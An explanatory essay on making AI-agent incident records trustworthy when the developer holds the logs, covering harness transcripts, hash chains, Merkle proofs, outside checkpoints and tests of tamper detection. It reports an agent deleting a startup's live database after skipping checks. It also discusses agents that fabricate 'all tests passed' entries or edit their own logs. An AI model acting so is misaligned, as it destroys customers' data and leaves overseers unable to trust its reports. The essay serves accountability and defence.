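# Keeping AI incident evidence trustworthy when the developer controls the logs

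## Who writes the record of an AI incident, and how it can mislead

*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) follows the OECD in defining an AI incident as an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly harms people's health, critical infrastructure, rights, property or the environment. Anyone investigating an incident relies on computer records, and more so as companies hand work to AI agents, which carry out tasks by calling other software, often with nobody watching. The company that built the agent usually wrote the software that makes those records. It also stores them and explains them to everyone else, and it may have to pay if they show that its product was at fault. A court, a regulator or an injured customer therefore needs a reason to believe the records beyond the company's word.

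### What the records are

A log is a time-ordered record of events that a computer system writes as it runs. *Cybersecurity Log Management Planning Guide* (Scarfone and Souppaya, 2023), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, divides a log into entries, each about one event, and defines an event as "an observable occurrence in a computing asset". An event gets an entry only if someone has set up the software to record it. Telemetry is data that a running system sends back to its maker or operator, such as the data a car sends to its manufacturer. Raw data are records as the system produced them, before anyone selects, summarises or redacts them.

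A language model only produces text, so an AI agent also needs a program, called the harness, to turn that text into action. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how the two work in a loop. The harness collects the agent's standing instructions, its stored memories and descriptions of the tools it may use, adds the user's request, and sends the whole list to the model. If the reply contains a tool call, such as a request to search the web or delete a file, the harness runs the tool, appends the result and sends the longer list back. The loop repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the harness reaches a limit on steps. The final list is more or less the transcript, which is the record of one agent's run, with its inputs, outputs, tool calls and, where the harness keeps it, the model's written reasoning. Users often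 see only part of the transcript, depending on the settings.

The program that runs the tools also records what they did, and *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) points out that no second party confirms that record. Even an accurate transcript may not establish what happened in the world. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, distinguishes the transcript from the outcome. A flight-booking agent can end its run with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether the database contains a reservation.

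### Who holds them

*AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (Dehghantanha and Homayoun, 2026) describes a hypothetical financial firm whose rented AI assistant begins steering clients towards a fraudulent product. The firm can collect prompts, logs and tool calls, but it cannot examine the model itself. The model's provider can examine the training data and the weights, the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. A regulator who investigates later has the inputs, the outputs and whatever the provider agrees to share. All three can investigate the incident in good faith and reach different conclusions.

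Who holds the records of an incident depends largely on who runs the harness. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) explains that if a customer runs it, the model's vendor receives only the calls to the model and can't see the tools or the rest of the agent's software. If the developer runs both the model and the harness, it holds nearly all the records. The cloud host, which rents out the computers and storage where the damage occurs, has its own logs. Victims tend to have only evidence of the effects, such as a missing file, an odd email or a bank statement.

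The AI system can also supply an account of the incident. In April 2026, a coding agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wiped the live database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental businesses, in nine seconds. According to TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the founder then asked the agent to explain itself and published the reply, which included an admission that it had skipped basic checks and acted on guesses. The agent generated that reply after the event, from whatever context the harness supplied. Reasoning that a model writes during a run is better evidence, though Ezell and colleagues caution that it does not always match the process that produced the action. Investigators can use either kind of account as a lead, but they need other evidence to confirm it.

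### A deleted database

In a hypothetical case, a retailer rents an AI agent from its developer, which runs both the model and the harness on its own servers. A cloud host stores the retailer's databases. Every request from the agent to the host passes through a gateway, a program the retailer runs to check and log requests. At 10:02 one morning, an employee tells the agent to delete the old test copy of the orders database, and at 10:04 the agent deletes the live database instead.

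| Record | Who controls it | What it contains | What it lacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model-call log | Developer | Each text sent to the model and each reply, with times and model version | Whether the harness acted on a reply |
| Harness log (the transcript) | Developer | The employee's request, the model's reasoning, tool calls and their results | Anything the harness did not write down |
| Gateway log | Retailer | The deletion request, its target, its time and the host's answer | The model's reasoning; the employee's words |
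| Host log | Cloud host | A valid deletion request under the retailer's account, and its completion | Whether a person, a script or an agent sent it |

The developer controls both the model-call log and the harness log, so agreement between them should not persuade anyone who distrusts the developer. The gateway log and the host log are independent records, which are accounts of the same events by parties the developer does not control. They are not neutral, since the retailer may be about to sue. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) reduces the matter to "who wrote it and who could change it", and those questions apply to the retailer's log as well.

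The host's view also has limits. In May 2026, docrocket-mad, a customer of the cloud host Railway, asked for help in a support thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*, after a command run inside a database had destroyed its contents. The customer was told that deleting a storage volume is an infrastructure event, for which Railway keeps safeguards, but that a command run inside the database is an ordinary user action. The volume and the service were intact and working as expected. If the retailer's agent had emptied the orders database from within, the host might have been able to show only that the machine was working normally.

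### How the evidence can fail

Sometimes an event is never saved to the transcript. Suppose the model's first reply in the retailer's case had asked to list the databases, back up the target and delete it, all at once. The harness accepts one tool call at a time, so it rejects the reply and asks again. The model now sends only the deletion, and the harness saves only this second reply. Dai and colleagues found this behaviour in the unmodified release of SWE-agent, a widely used harness. In one set of 28 runs, 19 of the saved records lacked tool calls that the model had made. Every line of the retailer's transcript would be true, but the omission would count against the model, because a reader would conclude that it never considered a backup. The first reply would still be in the model-call log, but someone would have to compare the log with the transcript to notice.

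A log can mislead because someone has edited it. Changing "the old test copy of the orders database" to "the orders database" in an employee's recorded instruction would make the employee appear to have ordered the harmful deletion. Someone could also invent an entry showing that the employee confirmed the deletion at 10:03. The developer could do this, but so could an intruder with access to the log or an agent that can write to its own records. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that the independent investigation of the Hugging Face incident highlighted attempts to "spoof or alter transcript evidence".

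Developers also delete records on schedule. If the developer erases transcripts after 30 days and the retailer's lawyers write in the sixth week, the harness log will already be gone. Ezell and colleagues reported in 2025 that Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default and for up to two years where it had detected violations of its usage policies. They also reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI offered approved customers contracts under which they stored nothing by default. Any holder can also lose records outside such schedules. In Zhao's hypothetical teaching case about a firm whose agent sends emails, a storage migration destroys an hour of the log that should list human approvals. The auditor cannot report an approval missing from that log as a violation, because someone may have given the approval and the migration may have destroyed the record of it.

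Even if a record survives, the developer might withhold the model's reasoning from the retailer, citing trade secrets or other customers' privacy. Plaintiffs accused Tesla of withholding data after a fatal crash in Key Largo, Florida. A company can also choose not to disclose that a record is defective. In July 2025 Zack Korman found that Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant for office documents, could summarise a file without leaving the usual trace in the customer's audit log if the user asked it not to link to the file. Korman's account, Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, describes the log as empty. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* (2025) says more precisely that the log entry did not capture the file's name. Microsoft fixed the fault in August and told Korman that it had no plans to disclose it. heise online's *AI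 assistant* reported that the company did not inform the affected customers or the public. A customer who relied on the incomplete log to investigate a leak from that period could have wrongly cleared someone.

Summaries can mislead by omission, which is harder to notice. The developer's public report on the retailer's loss might read: "At 10:02 a user instructed the agent to delete a database. At 10:04 the agent completed the deletion." Both sentences are true, but only the raw data would reveal that the user had named a different database. Still, leaving out details is often defensible. Ezell and colleagues discuss EchoLeak, a flaw that let attackers extract confidential data from Copilot by sending it a malicious email. The public advisories described the attack but omitted the sensitive details that would have shown how and why Copilot complied.

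Finally, people misread accurate records. The host's log in the example contains a valid request under the retailer's account, and the host may sincerely conclude that the retailer deleted its own data. Something similar happened to PocketOS, which was hosted by Railway. Abdelwahab explains in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the agent had found an access token on the user's machine, and that Railway's system treated its request like one from any command-line tool or automated script. The deletion also made the backups look unavailable in Railway's interface, though offsite copies existed. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* first reported the data as apparently unrecoverable, and within days reported that Railway had restored it. The possible misreading in Zhao's email case is subtler. A logged click on "confirm" in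 an agent's chat window shows that the interface recorded a click under somebody's account, but not that the person had authority to approve the action or understood it.

### Four properties of a record

A record has integrity if it has not changed since the system or person wrote it. It is complete if every relevant event was recorded and handed over. It is authentic if, in the words of NIST's *authenticity* entry, its data "originated from its purported source". It is available if the people entitled to it can obtain and read it when they need it. Vendors' talk of "tamper-proof logs" does not distinguish between these properties, and a record can have any one of them without the others.

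A record can have integrity, authenticity, completeness or accessibility without the other three, as four hypothetical files about the retailer's database show. The first has integrity because nobody has changed it since it was written, but an engineer typed it from memory the next day, labelled it "harness log", forgot the deletion request and locked the file in an archive closed to outsiders. The second is authentic because its remaining entries come from a real harness log, but somebody has cut several others and nobody can decrypt the disk. The third is complete because it covers every event and the retailer received all of it, but staff compiled it by hand and passed it off as harness output, somebody has since changed one of the times, and only the developer's software can open it. The fourth is accessible because anyone can read it on a public web page, but it is an imitation log that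 omits the deletion, and staff have revised it twice.

Even a record with all four properties can contain a falsehood. Zhao notes that auditors treat completeness (every event has an entry) separately from occurrence (every entry describes something that happened). If a harness adds a false entry as it runs, the file is still unchanged, from the stated source, available and complete. Hash chains, which link entries by short fingerprints, reveal later edits but not entries that were false when written. When Dai and colleagues made a harness omit or fabricate entries during its runs, its hash chain still verified every time.

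### The developer's conflict of interest

A developer whose agent has just destroyed a customer's data stands to lose money, reputation and perhaps its regulator's goodwill if the record is unfavorable. Ezell and colleagues say that developers have "poor incentives" to share some of their findings with outsiders. The developer can slant the record without forging anything, because it decides which logs to search, which entries count as relevant and how to word the summary, and it can plausibly defend each choice.

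Other parties also have an interest in what the record shows. The retailer would like its employee's instruction to look clear, and the host would like its safeguards to look adequate. Railway had its own conduct to defend, and its account of the PocketOS deletion focuses on the agent and the overly broad token. Railway also concedes that the route the agent used deleted data immediately, while its dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo the same action. An admission like this is usually more reliable than the rest of a company's statement because it goes against the company's interest.

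The inquiry should include the developer because no one knows the system better. The developer has the full documentation, can match a complaint to the relevant activity log, and knows which tools it connected to the agent. Without help from the developer's engineers, the retailer's lawyers might have the entire transcript and still not know why the harness rejected a reply.

Most of the gaps that researchers have traced have ordinary causes. Dai and colleagues compared 365 unaltered records with an outside account of the same runs and found 33 that would mislead a reader, nearly all from SWE-agent. The harness did not save what it rejected, and nobody was trying to hide anything. Dehghantanha and Homayoun observe that systems rarely keep the assembled text that the model received at each step, which is among the most useful evidence an investigator could have. *Open Problems in AI Incident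 Governance* (2026) adds that deployers may be unable to monitor context that users supply, that existing memory systems for agents may not support tracing an incident, and that logging user data threatens privacy even when pseudonyms replace names. A company may therefore keep fewer records to protect its users' privacy.

These studies count faults but cannot establish motives. In the Copilot case, the logging fault looks like an ordinary bug, which Korman found by accident while testing another product, but Microsoft chose not to tell its customers about it. The conflict of interest probably does more damage when a company knows its records are wrong and has to choose whom to tell than when programmers write the logging code. The retailer has a transcript with no backup request in it, and cannot tell from the transcript whether software or a person dropped the entry.

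## Detecting changes to a log with hashes and outside checkpoints

Altering a log after an incident can require only a text editor. In *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document*, Haber and Stornetta (1991) compared digital files with a laboratory notebook, whose numbered, sewn-in pages are filled in order without blanks, so a torn-out page or a squeezed-in line is easy to spot. A digital file can change without leaving any mark on the disk that stores it, so they proposed making changes detectable from the data itself. Today's tamper-evident logs still build on this idea. These methods detect changes to what a log already contains, but they cannot prevent changes or reveal events that the harness never recorded.

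### A chain of hashes

A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint, called a hash. The same data always give the same hash, and changed data should give a different one. In a hash chain, the log's keeper computes a new hash for every entry, using both the entry and the hash before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), entry i)

Here H is the hash function, h(i) is the hash after entry i, and h(0) is an agreed starting value, such as 0.

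A toy hash function adds the previous hash to the entry, squares the sum and keeps the last three digits. Suppose an AI agent pays a company's bills and its log lists three payments, of $123, $912 and $47. The square of 123 is 15,129, so the first hash is 129. Adding 912 gives 1,041, whose square is 1,083,681, so the second hash is 681. Adding 47 gives 728, whose square is 529,984, so the third is 984.

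The keeper now wants the log to show a second payment of $112. If it changes only that entry, anyone who recomputes the hashes will get 081 where the log has 681, so the keeper recomputes every hash from the edit onwards.

| Entry | Original payment | Original hash | Payment after the edit | Recomputed hash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $123 | 129 | $123 | 129 |
| 2 | $912 | 681 | $112 | 081 |
| 3 | $47 | 984 | $47 | 384 |

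The edited log is now internally consistent, so nobody can detect the change by examining that file alone. An outsider who recorded the number 984 before the edit can detect it, because the edited log ends in 384. A hash held in this way by someone other than the log's keeper is called a checkpoint. This one covers all three payments, even if its holder never saw any of them. A checkpoint taken after the first payment would not reveal the edit, because both versions have 129 at that point.

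The toy function also makes it easy to find a collision, which is two inputs with the same hash. Replacing $912 with $1,912 gives the same second hash, 681, so the keeper could add a thousand dollars to the payment and the checkpoint would still match. Haber and Stornetta required a function that makes finding a collision computationally infeasible. SHA-256, a common choice today, produces 32-byte hashes, which allows about 10^77 different values.

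Outsiders learn little when a developer describes its log as "hash-chained" unless it also says who holds the checkpoints. If the developer holds them all, outsiders must still take its word that the log hasn't been changed.

### Trees and short proofs

Hash chains are slow to check because someone who holds only the latest checkpoint must work through every later entry to confirm an old one. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) calculates that for a randomly chosen event in a log of 80 million, the keeper would have to send 40 million hashes on average, or about 800 megabytes.

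A Merkle tree, named after the cryptographer Ralph Merkle, solves this by combining hashes in pairs. *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping* (Bayer, Haber and Stornetta, 1992) likens this to a knockout tournament. In a log of four entries with hashes a, b, c and d, the keeper hashes a and b together to get p, and c and d together to get q. The keeper then hashes p and q together to get r, the root of the tree. The root serves as the checkpoint because changing any entry would change the root.

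To prove that the third entry is in the log, the keeper supplies the entry along with d and p. The checker hashes the entry to get c, combines c with d to get q, combines p with q, and compares the result with the root it already holds. This is called an inclusion proof, and it lets the checker confirm the entry without seeing the other three.

Each extra level of the tree doubles the number of entries it can hold but adds only one hash to the proof. Twenty levels can hold 2^20 (1,048,576) entries, so a proof for a log of a million entries needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes per hash. Crosby and Wallach's prototype, which handled the 80-million-event log, returned complete proofs of about 3 kilobytes.

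A consistency proof shows whether today's log still contains yesterday's log, unchanged and in the same order. Suppose an auditor holds the root r of the four-entry log, and the log has since grown to seven entries with a new root, s. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling) defines the tree so that the first four entries make up the whole left side. The keeper only needs to supply t, the hash of the right side, and the auditor checks that r and t together hash to s. If they do, the first four entries are unchanged.

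Some earlier checkpoints require more hashes, such as four when the log has grown from three entries to seven. The maximum is the base-2 logarithm of the number of entries, rounded up, plus one, so a log of a million entries never needs more than 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

Proofs this small remove the main practical excuse for not checking, but somebody still has to ask for them. Crosby and Wallach argue that if the keeper knows nobody will ever audit a checkpoint, it can safely tamper with whatever that checkpoint covers, so the log is not tamper-evident at all. They suggest that auditors could check a random sample, because a keeper that tampers regularly would soon be caught.

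### Shortened, forked and back-dated logs

A keeper can delete the last entries of a log without editing the rest. If it removes the $47 payment from the toy log, the two remaining entries still form a valid chain, ending in 681. Ma and Tsudik, in *A New Approach to Secure Logging*, call this a truncation attack. They consider it realistic because an intruder often wants first to delete the latest entries, which cover the moments just before the break-in. A checkpoint that includes the number of entries makes the deletion detectable. Anyone holding a checkpoint with "three entries, 984" can tell that the third entry is missing from the log. Entries added since the latest checkpoint are not protected.

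Checkpoints can also fail if the keeper gives different ones to different people, which cryptographers call equivocation. It might show a regulator the payment log that ends in 984 and a customer the one that ends in 384. Each would check the log against its own checkpoint and find nothing wrong. The log has forked into two histories, and the regulator and the customer can discover this only by comparing their checkpoints.

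Crosby and Wallach build such comparisons into their design. The keeper signs every checkpoint together with its position in the log, and customers pass each one to auditors as soon as they receive it. These outside holders act as witnesses. If two witnesses hold signed checkpoints for the same position with different hashes, the keeper's signatures prove that it issued conflicting versions of the log. If the checkpoints are from different positions, the witnesses demand a consistency proof, which the keeper cannot produce for two conflicting histories. The scheme works only if every checkpoint reaches an honest auditor who uses it. Witnesses who all depend on the developer for their income would be a poor choice.

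Haber and Stornetta devised a way to pick witnesses that is hard to rig. The hash of a document goes into a random-number generator, whose output selects k users, and each of them signs the hash and the time. A forger would need a document whose hash selects only accomplices. If a fraction ε of all users are willing to cheat, the forger should expect to try (1/ε)^k documents before finding one. With half of all users corrupt and 40 witnesses, that is 2^40, or about a trillion attempts.

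Haber and Stornetta set out to prevent back-dating. For example, a developer might write a false record of human approval a week after an incident and date it to the morning of the incident. Their time-stamping service receives only a document's hash, so it never sees the contents, and each certificate it issues includes details from the one before. To back-date a document, the service would have to insert the document's hash into certificates that other customers already hold. The one remaining attack they identified was to fabricate a chain of certificates longer than even the most suspicious challenger would check.

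Publishing checkpoints defeats that trick, because a challenger can stop checking the chain at the first public one. Bayer and colleagues suggested printing a daily root hash in newspaper advertisements, which libraries in many places would preserve on microfilm. They also described a company that chains its own accounting records and sends out only the final hash for each period. A developer could do something close to this with an agent's log today. According to Decentralized Thoughts' *The First Blockchain or How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (2020), the company Surety has used the scheme since 1995. Photographs from 2018 show Haber holding *The New York Times* with the current hash circled in red.

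A public timestamp proves that a record existed by a certain date, but the record may be much older, and it may be false. To show that a record is no older than a certain date, its writer must include something that nobody could have predicted earlier, such as the previous day's published hash. Together, the included hash and the timestamp show the earliest and latest dates on which the record could have been written.

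### Stolen keys

In many logs, the logging machine also uses a secret key to compute an authentication code for each entry, a kind of hash that only someone with the key can produce. An intruder who takes over the machine and finds the key can rewrite old entries and give them valid codes.

The usual remedy is to keep replacing the key and destroying the old one, so that someone who steals the current key cannot use it to forge earlier entries. Ma and Tsudik credit Mihir Bellare and Bennet Yee with first defining this property for audit logs. Bellare and Yee's *Forward-Security in Private-Key Cryptography* (2001) grew out of a 1998 draft. *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1998) presented a complete logging scheme based on the property. After writing each entry, the machine hashes the current key to get the next one and permanently deletes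 the old one. An intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds the key for entry 501 and can forge that entry and all later ones, but cannot reverse the hash to recover the first 500 keys. A trusted computer elsewhere keeps the first key and can recompute all the others to check the log.

Researchers disagree about whether the trusted computer can detect truncation. Schneier and Kelsey write that it will notice deletions the next time the two machines communicate. Ma and Tsudik reply that it cannot notice a missing end unless it knows how many entries to expect, and most systems write entries at irregular intervals. Both are partly right. An intruder who cuts the log back to entry 450 cannot add a valid closing entry there, because key 451 no longer exists. But a log that is still running, or whose machine crashed, also has no closing entry, so a missing one does not prove truncation. Ma and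 Tsudik's solution combines each new code with a single running code for the whole log and erases the individual codes, so an intruder cannot recover the code for a shorter version.

Ma and Tsudik also describe a weakness in Schneier and Kelsey's scheme. An intermediate reviewer on site follows the hash chain and asks the trusted computer to confirm only the final code, so an intruder with the current key can alter older entries, recompute the chain and produce a valid final code. The trusted computer would detect this if it later received the log and checked every code, but the reviewer would already have accepted the altered entries.

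All of these schemes assume that the machine destroyed its old keys. A developer that controls the machine from the start could save a copy of the first key and derive all the later ones from it. Crosby and Wallach instead treat the log's keeper as untrustworthy from the first entry, so their design depends on outside auditors. When a developer keeps a log about its own product, destroying keys mainly protects against intruders and against agents that reach their own records, and outside checkpoints are needed to protect against the developer.

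The keys people use to sign approvals can be stolen too. Fernandez (2026), in *Identity-Bound Governance Under Execution Uncertainty*, proposes a signed record of who allowed a halted AI agent to resume. Someone with a stolen key could forge a record that passes every check, and the proposal leaves that problem to other measures, such as replacing keys or requiring several signatures. When Fernandez required two signatures, the system rejected all 2,000 attempts made with a single stolen key.

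Bayer and colleagues pointed out that a signature remains good evidence after its signing key is stolen if someone timestamped the document and signature together before the theft, because only the key's rightful owner could have made the signature then. The same method can renew a timestamp before its hash function becomes unsafe, provided the new timestamp covers both the document and the old timestamp certificate. This matters for incident records because a lawsuit can begin years after the event.

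### Certificate Transparency

The largest working system that uses these ideas is Certificate Transparency, which protects websites. When a browser connects to a bank's site, the site presents a certificate in which a company called a certification authority vouches for the site's identity. If an authority issues a certificate to the wrong party, that party can pose as the bank. Anyone can look for such certificates in Certificate Transparency's public logs.

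When an authority submits a certificate, the log returns a signed timestamp as a promise to include it. Browsers such as Chrome and Safari reject public certificates without these timestamps, so authorities have a strong reason to submit their certificates. Anyone who has seen a timestamp can later demand an inclusion proof, and if the log cannot provide one, the timestamp is signed evidence that it broke its promise. The bank, or a monitoring service working for it, regularly downloads new entries and looks for certificates it did not request. Laurie and colleagues note that the logs' Merkle trees are essentially the same as Crosby and Wallach's.

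Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a misbehaving log can still equivocate by showing different versions to different users, so users have to treat each log as a trusted third party. They leave the remedies to other documents.

Laurie and colleagues say the same mechanism could log any kind of data, and the mathematics would work as well for AI agents' records. Monitoring would be harder to reproduce because agent transcripts are usually confidential and users seldom know how many tool calls to expect, whereas certificates are public and a bank knows which ones it requested. Outsiders could therefore confirm that a developer's log had not changed without being able to judge whether its entries made sense.

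### Tests on an AI agent's log

*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) builds and tests such a log for AI agents. The recorder intercepts every tool call and writes a structured entry with the action the model proposed, the safety rules the system applied, any human approval, the command that ran and its effects. It also records which documents the agent had read, which software versions were running and which other agent, if any, had delegated the task. It leaves out the model's written reasoning, partly for privacy and partly because some model providers' contracts may forbid logging it.

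The recorder links the entries in a hash chain and groups them into batches of 100, each with its own Merkle tree. It hashes each batch's root together with the result for the previous batch, so a missing batch leaves a visible gap. It publishes the combined hash on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain and no single company can rewrite. If the developer later publishes a conflicting hash for the same batch, the earlier hash counts and the later one is evidence of misconduct.

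For the main test, the researchers generated a log of 10,000 events and attacked it in four ways. They made each attack at ten positions, eight spread through the log and two at the end. They then repeated the attacks with different layers of protection switched on.

| Attack | Plain log | Hash chain | Chain and Merkle trees | With outside checkpoints |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Editing an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
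| Deleting an entry | 0% | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Swapping entries | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Forking the log | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

There were no false alarms. With the hash chain alone, the checking program missed edits and deletions at one of the ten positions, the final entry. A change to any other entry is detectable because the next entry contains its hash, but no entry follows the last one. The Merkle layer caught these changes because the recorder had stored the hash of every entry when it completed each batch. The 10,000 events filled exactly 100 batches, so the last entry was in a completed batch. An entry in an incomplete batch would not have had this protection.

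The first three rows cover a careless attacker, who changes entries but leaves the stored hashes alone. A developer with full control of its own machines could also recompute the hashes, as the keeper of the payment log did, and so create a second, internally valid history (a fork). The last row of the table, where the local layers detected nothing, therefore matters most when the developer is the suspect.

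The researchers tested forks by recording one history, publishing its checkpoints, and then using a separate recorder to write a different continuation. Every batch in the false continuation conflicted with the published checkpoints at all ten positions. Without those checkpoints, both versions looked genuine.

The percentages show that the design works as expected, but they don't estimate how much real tampering it would catch, because the events were artificial and the detection results come from a single run. The researchers also did not test the blockchain against other kinds of outside checkpoint. They argue for it because two companies in a dispute need not have agreed beforehand on whom to trust. Where a company and its auditor have already agreed on whom to trust, Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a shared public log or a timestamping authority may be cheaper and simpler.

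### How much a keeper can rewrite between checkpoints

Whatever the technology, a keeper can rewrite everything it has logged since the last checkpoint without anyone noticing. The length of this exposed period is the number of entries between checkpoints multiplied by the average time between entries. For an agent that logs one event per second, Bindschaedler and colleagues calculated this period and the price of checkpointing 100,000 events, either directly on the Ethereum blockchain or on a cheaper network built on top of it.

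| Entries per checkpoint | Exposed period | Cost on Ethereum | Cost on the cheaper network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 seconds | $68,850 | $22.95 |
| 100 | 100 seconds | $6,885 | $2.30 |
| 1,000 | About 17 minutes | $689 | $0.23 |

The costs are projections based on measured usage and assumed prices, but on the cheaper network they are trivial for any company that runs agents commercially. The recorder added about 48 millionths of a second and 512 bytes of storage to a typical event.

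The agent that wiped PocketOS's database took nine seconds. With checkpoints a hundred seconds apart, an incident that short could begin and end between two of them, leaving the developer up to a minute and a half to rewrite the record of it. In practice, that would require a prepared program or a very quick decision. With a daily checkpoint in a newspaper, the developer's staff could discover the damage, hold a meeting and edit the log before the next checkpoint, which would then lock in the edited version.

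Schneier and Kelsey let a system's designer choose how often the machine contacts the trusted computer. If the designer expects break-ins as often as once a minute, the machine should send its entries out at least once or twice a minute. They add that with a fast, reliable and permanent connection, the machine could send every entry as it writes it, and the problem would not arise. An outside party would then hold the log itself, which raises confidentiality concerns that sending a 32-byte hash does not.

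The developer might also delay a checkpoint after something has gone wrong. Bindschaedler and colleagues list this among the limits of their system and suggest monitoring whether checkpoints arrive regularly. This is easier if checkpoints are due at fixed times, such as every hour, because an inactive agent can still send its latest hash. If they are due only after every hundred events, a monitor can't tell an inactive agent from a developer who is stalling.

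### Publishing hashes without revealing user data

A developer can publish a checkpoint without disclosing anything its users wrote. The root of a Merkle tree is 32 bytes of apparently random data, and nobody can work backwards from it to the entries. Bindschaedler and colleagues keep the sensitive content in a separate, encrypted store. The chain holds only a short record of each event, such as its time, the name of the tool and a hash of the content.

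The system encrypts each event with its own key, which it derives from a key for the whole batch. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand can receive three keys, decrypt those events, and confirm that each one matches its hash and belongs to the published batch, while the other 997 remain unreadable. This depends on the developer's cooperation. It also offers little protection against a court order for the batch key, since that key decrypts every event in the batch.

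When a developer hands over only selected entries, others may suspect that it has left out the awkward ones. Crosby and Wallach partly solve this by letting whoever submits an entry attach a label, such as "important". Every branch of the tree above a labelled entry gets the label too, so an auditor who asks for all the important entries also receives proof that the omitted branches contain none. If every deletion by an agent were labelled, a customer could obtain all the logged deletions and no other entries. However, the proof can't reveal deletions that were logged without the label, and Crosby and Wallach assume that submitters label entries honestly.

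Privacy law may require a developer to delete a user's data, but removing an entry breaks a hash chain. The developer can resolve most of this conflict by keeping the encrypted content separate from the chain. Destroying the encryption key then makes the content unreadable, while the hash stays in place so that the rest of the log can still be verified. Bindschaedler and colleagues warn that destroying the key for a single event is not enough, because anyone with the batch key can derive it again. The batch keys come from one master secret, so by the same reasoning the developer must also destroy that secret or move the data it wants to keep to new keys.

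A hash that remains after content is deleted can reveal the content if it was easy to guess. In the Flight Recorder, the hash covers the unencrypted content. Someone who has the event record and suspects that the deleted text was one of a few thousand possibilities could hash each one and look for a match, unless the content also included something unpredictable. Schneier and Kelsey's chain hashes the encrypted version instead, so no one can test a guess once the key is gone. Bindschaedler and colleagues say that whether destroying keys satisfies the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, depends on the jurisdiction, the company's retention policy and whether the remaining details can be linked to a person.

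Crosby and Wallach's labels also let the developer delete log entries under rules that everyone accepts beforehand. For example, the parties might agree that the developer may delete any entry not marked "important". The developer then replaces whole branches of the tree with their hashes and can prove that those branches contained no entries marked "important". A customer who arrives after the deletion cannot recover the missing text, but can see where in the log it was and check whether the rule allowed its removal.

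## Showing that nothing was left out

Suppose the developer in the retailer's case hands over a signed, hash-chained transcript, and it matches every checkpoint that outsiders hold. The developer's lawyers say that this settles what happened. Their argument has four premises:

1. The harness wrote an entry for every relevant event.
2. Every entry was true when the harness wrote it.
3. Nobody has changed or removed an entry since.
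4. The retailer has received the whole log.

Signatures, hashes and outside checkpoints are good evidence that nobody has changed the log and that the retailer has all of it, up to the latest checkpoint. They don't help show that the harness recorded every event or that its records are accurate. Bindschaedler and colleagues explicitly list completeness as a non-goal of their Flight Recorder.

### Events that never became entries

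A log can lose an event by accident. In *No Decision Without a Record*, Shaw (2026) imagines an agent that asks to refund a customer $450. A program that checks each action against company policy approves the refund, and the agent pays it. A moment later, the database that stores the approvals crashes and loses its last few seconds of data, including this approval. The hash chain still verifies after the restart because only its most recent entries are missing. An outside checkpoint would expose the loss only if somebody had taken it between the approval and the crash.

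Shaw reproduced this by setting a database to report entries as saved before they had reached the disk. Crashes in five runs destroyed seven decisions that the requesting program had already received, yet every chain verified. The remedy is to save the entry before answering, and to refuse the request if saving fails. Shaw tested a system built this way with 13 kinds of fault and about 156,000 requests, and found no answer without an entry. Saving first slows the system down. On Shaw's laptop, one customer's log could sustain a median of 58.5 decisions a second. It also leaves entries for actions that may never have happened. The log held 287 decisions that never reached the requester and 4,548 that arrived too late to use, so an investigator cannot assume that an approved action was carried out.

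Shaw assumes that the operator is honest and that every action passes through the checking program. In a dispute with a developer, both assumptions are in question.

Numbering log entries solves part of the problem. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed monitoring design for groups of AI agents, places recorders outside the agents at five points, including model calls, tool calls and writes to memory. Each recorder numbers the events it records, so a jump from 41 to 43 shows that entry 42 is missing. An action that takes a route with no recorder gets no number, so it leaves no gap. The design explicitly assumes that this won't happen.

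### Entries that were false from the start

To test whether a hash chain reveals false entries, Dai and colleagues modified aider, a coding harness, to falsify its record as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model. In another 14 it added a paragraph the model had never written, reporting that every software test had passed. The harness computed a hash chain over its record throughout, and the chain verified in all 28 runs because nobody had changed the records afterwards.

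Most agent software lacks even that protection. The same researchers audited the source code of 16 agent frameworks, looking for a record that an outsider could check without trusting the framework. None kept one, though three had an append-only log that the framework itself writes. A language model read the code and had to quote a file and line for each verdict. A model from another company reached the same verdict on 15 frameworks and gave the sixteenth partial credit, where the first model had given none. *Auditable Agents* (2026), an earlier paper from Zhao's group, found tamper-evident records in only two of the approaches it surveyed.

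### Fixing the claim before reading the log

"What happened?" is a hard question to check against records. The method in Zhao's *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, which adapts the way auditors test companies' statements, starts from a specific claim. Before anyone reads a log, the parties must fix four things:

- the policy that the agent was supposed to follow, and its version;
- the actions and the period that the claim covers;
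- the records that would settle it, who writes each one, and that the checker can obtain them;
- the rule for reaching a verdict.

In Zhao's teaching case, a firm states that "a person approves every external email" its document agent sends. The statement names no policy, dates or records. The rewritten claim is that every email with an attachment that the agent sent outside the firm in March 2026 complied with version 3 of policy P-7. This policy requires a signed-in person to approve the recipient and the attachment before sending. Three records are relevant: the agent's own log, the approvals issued by a separate authorization server, and the delivery log of a mail gateway that every outgoing email must pass through.

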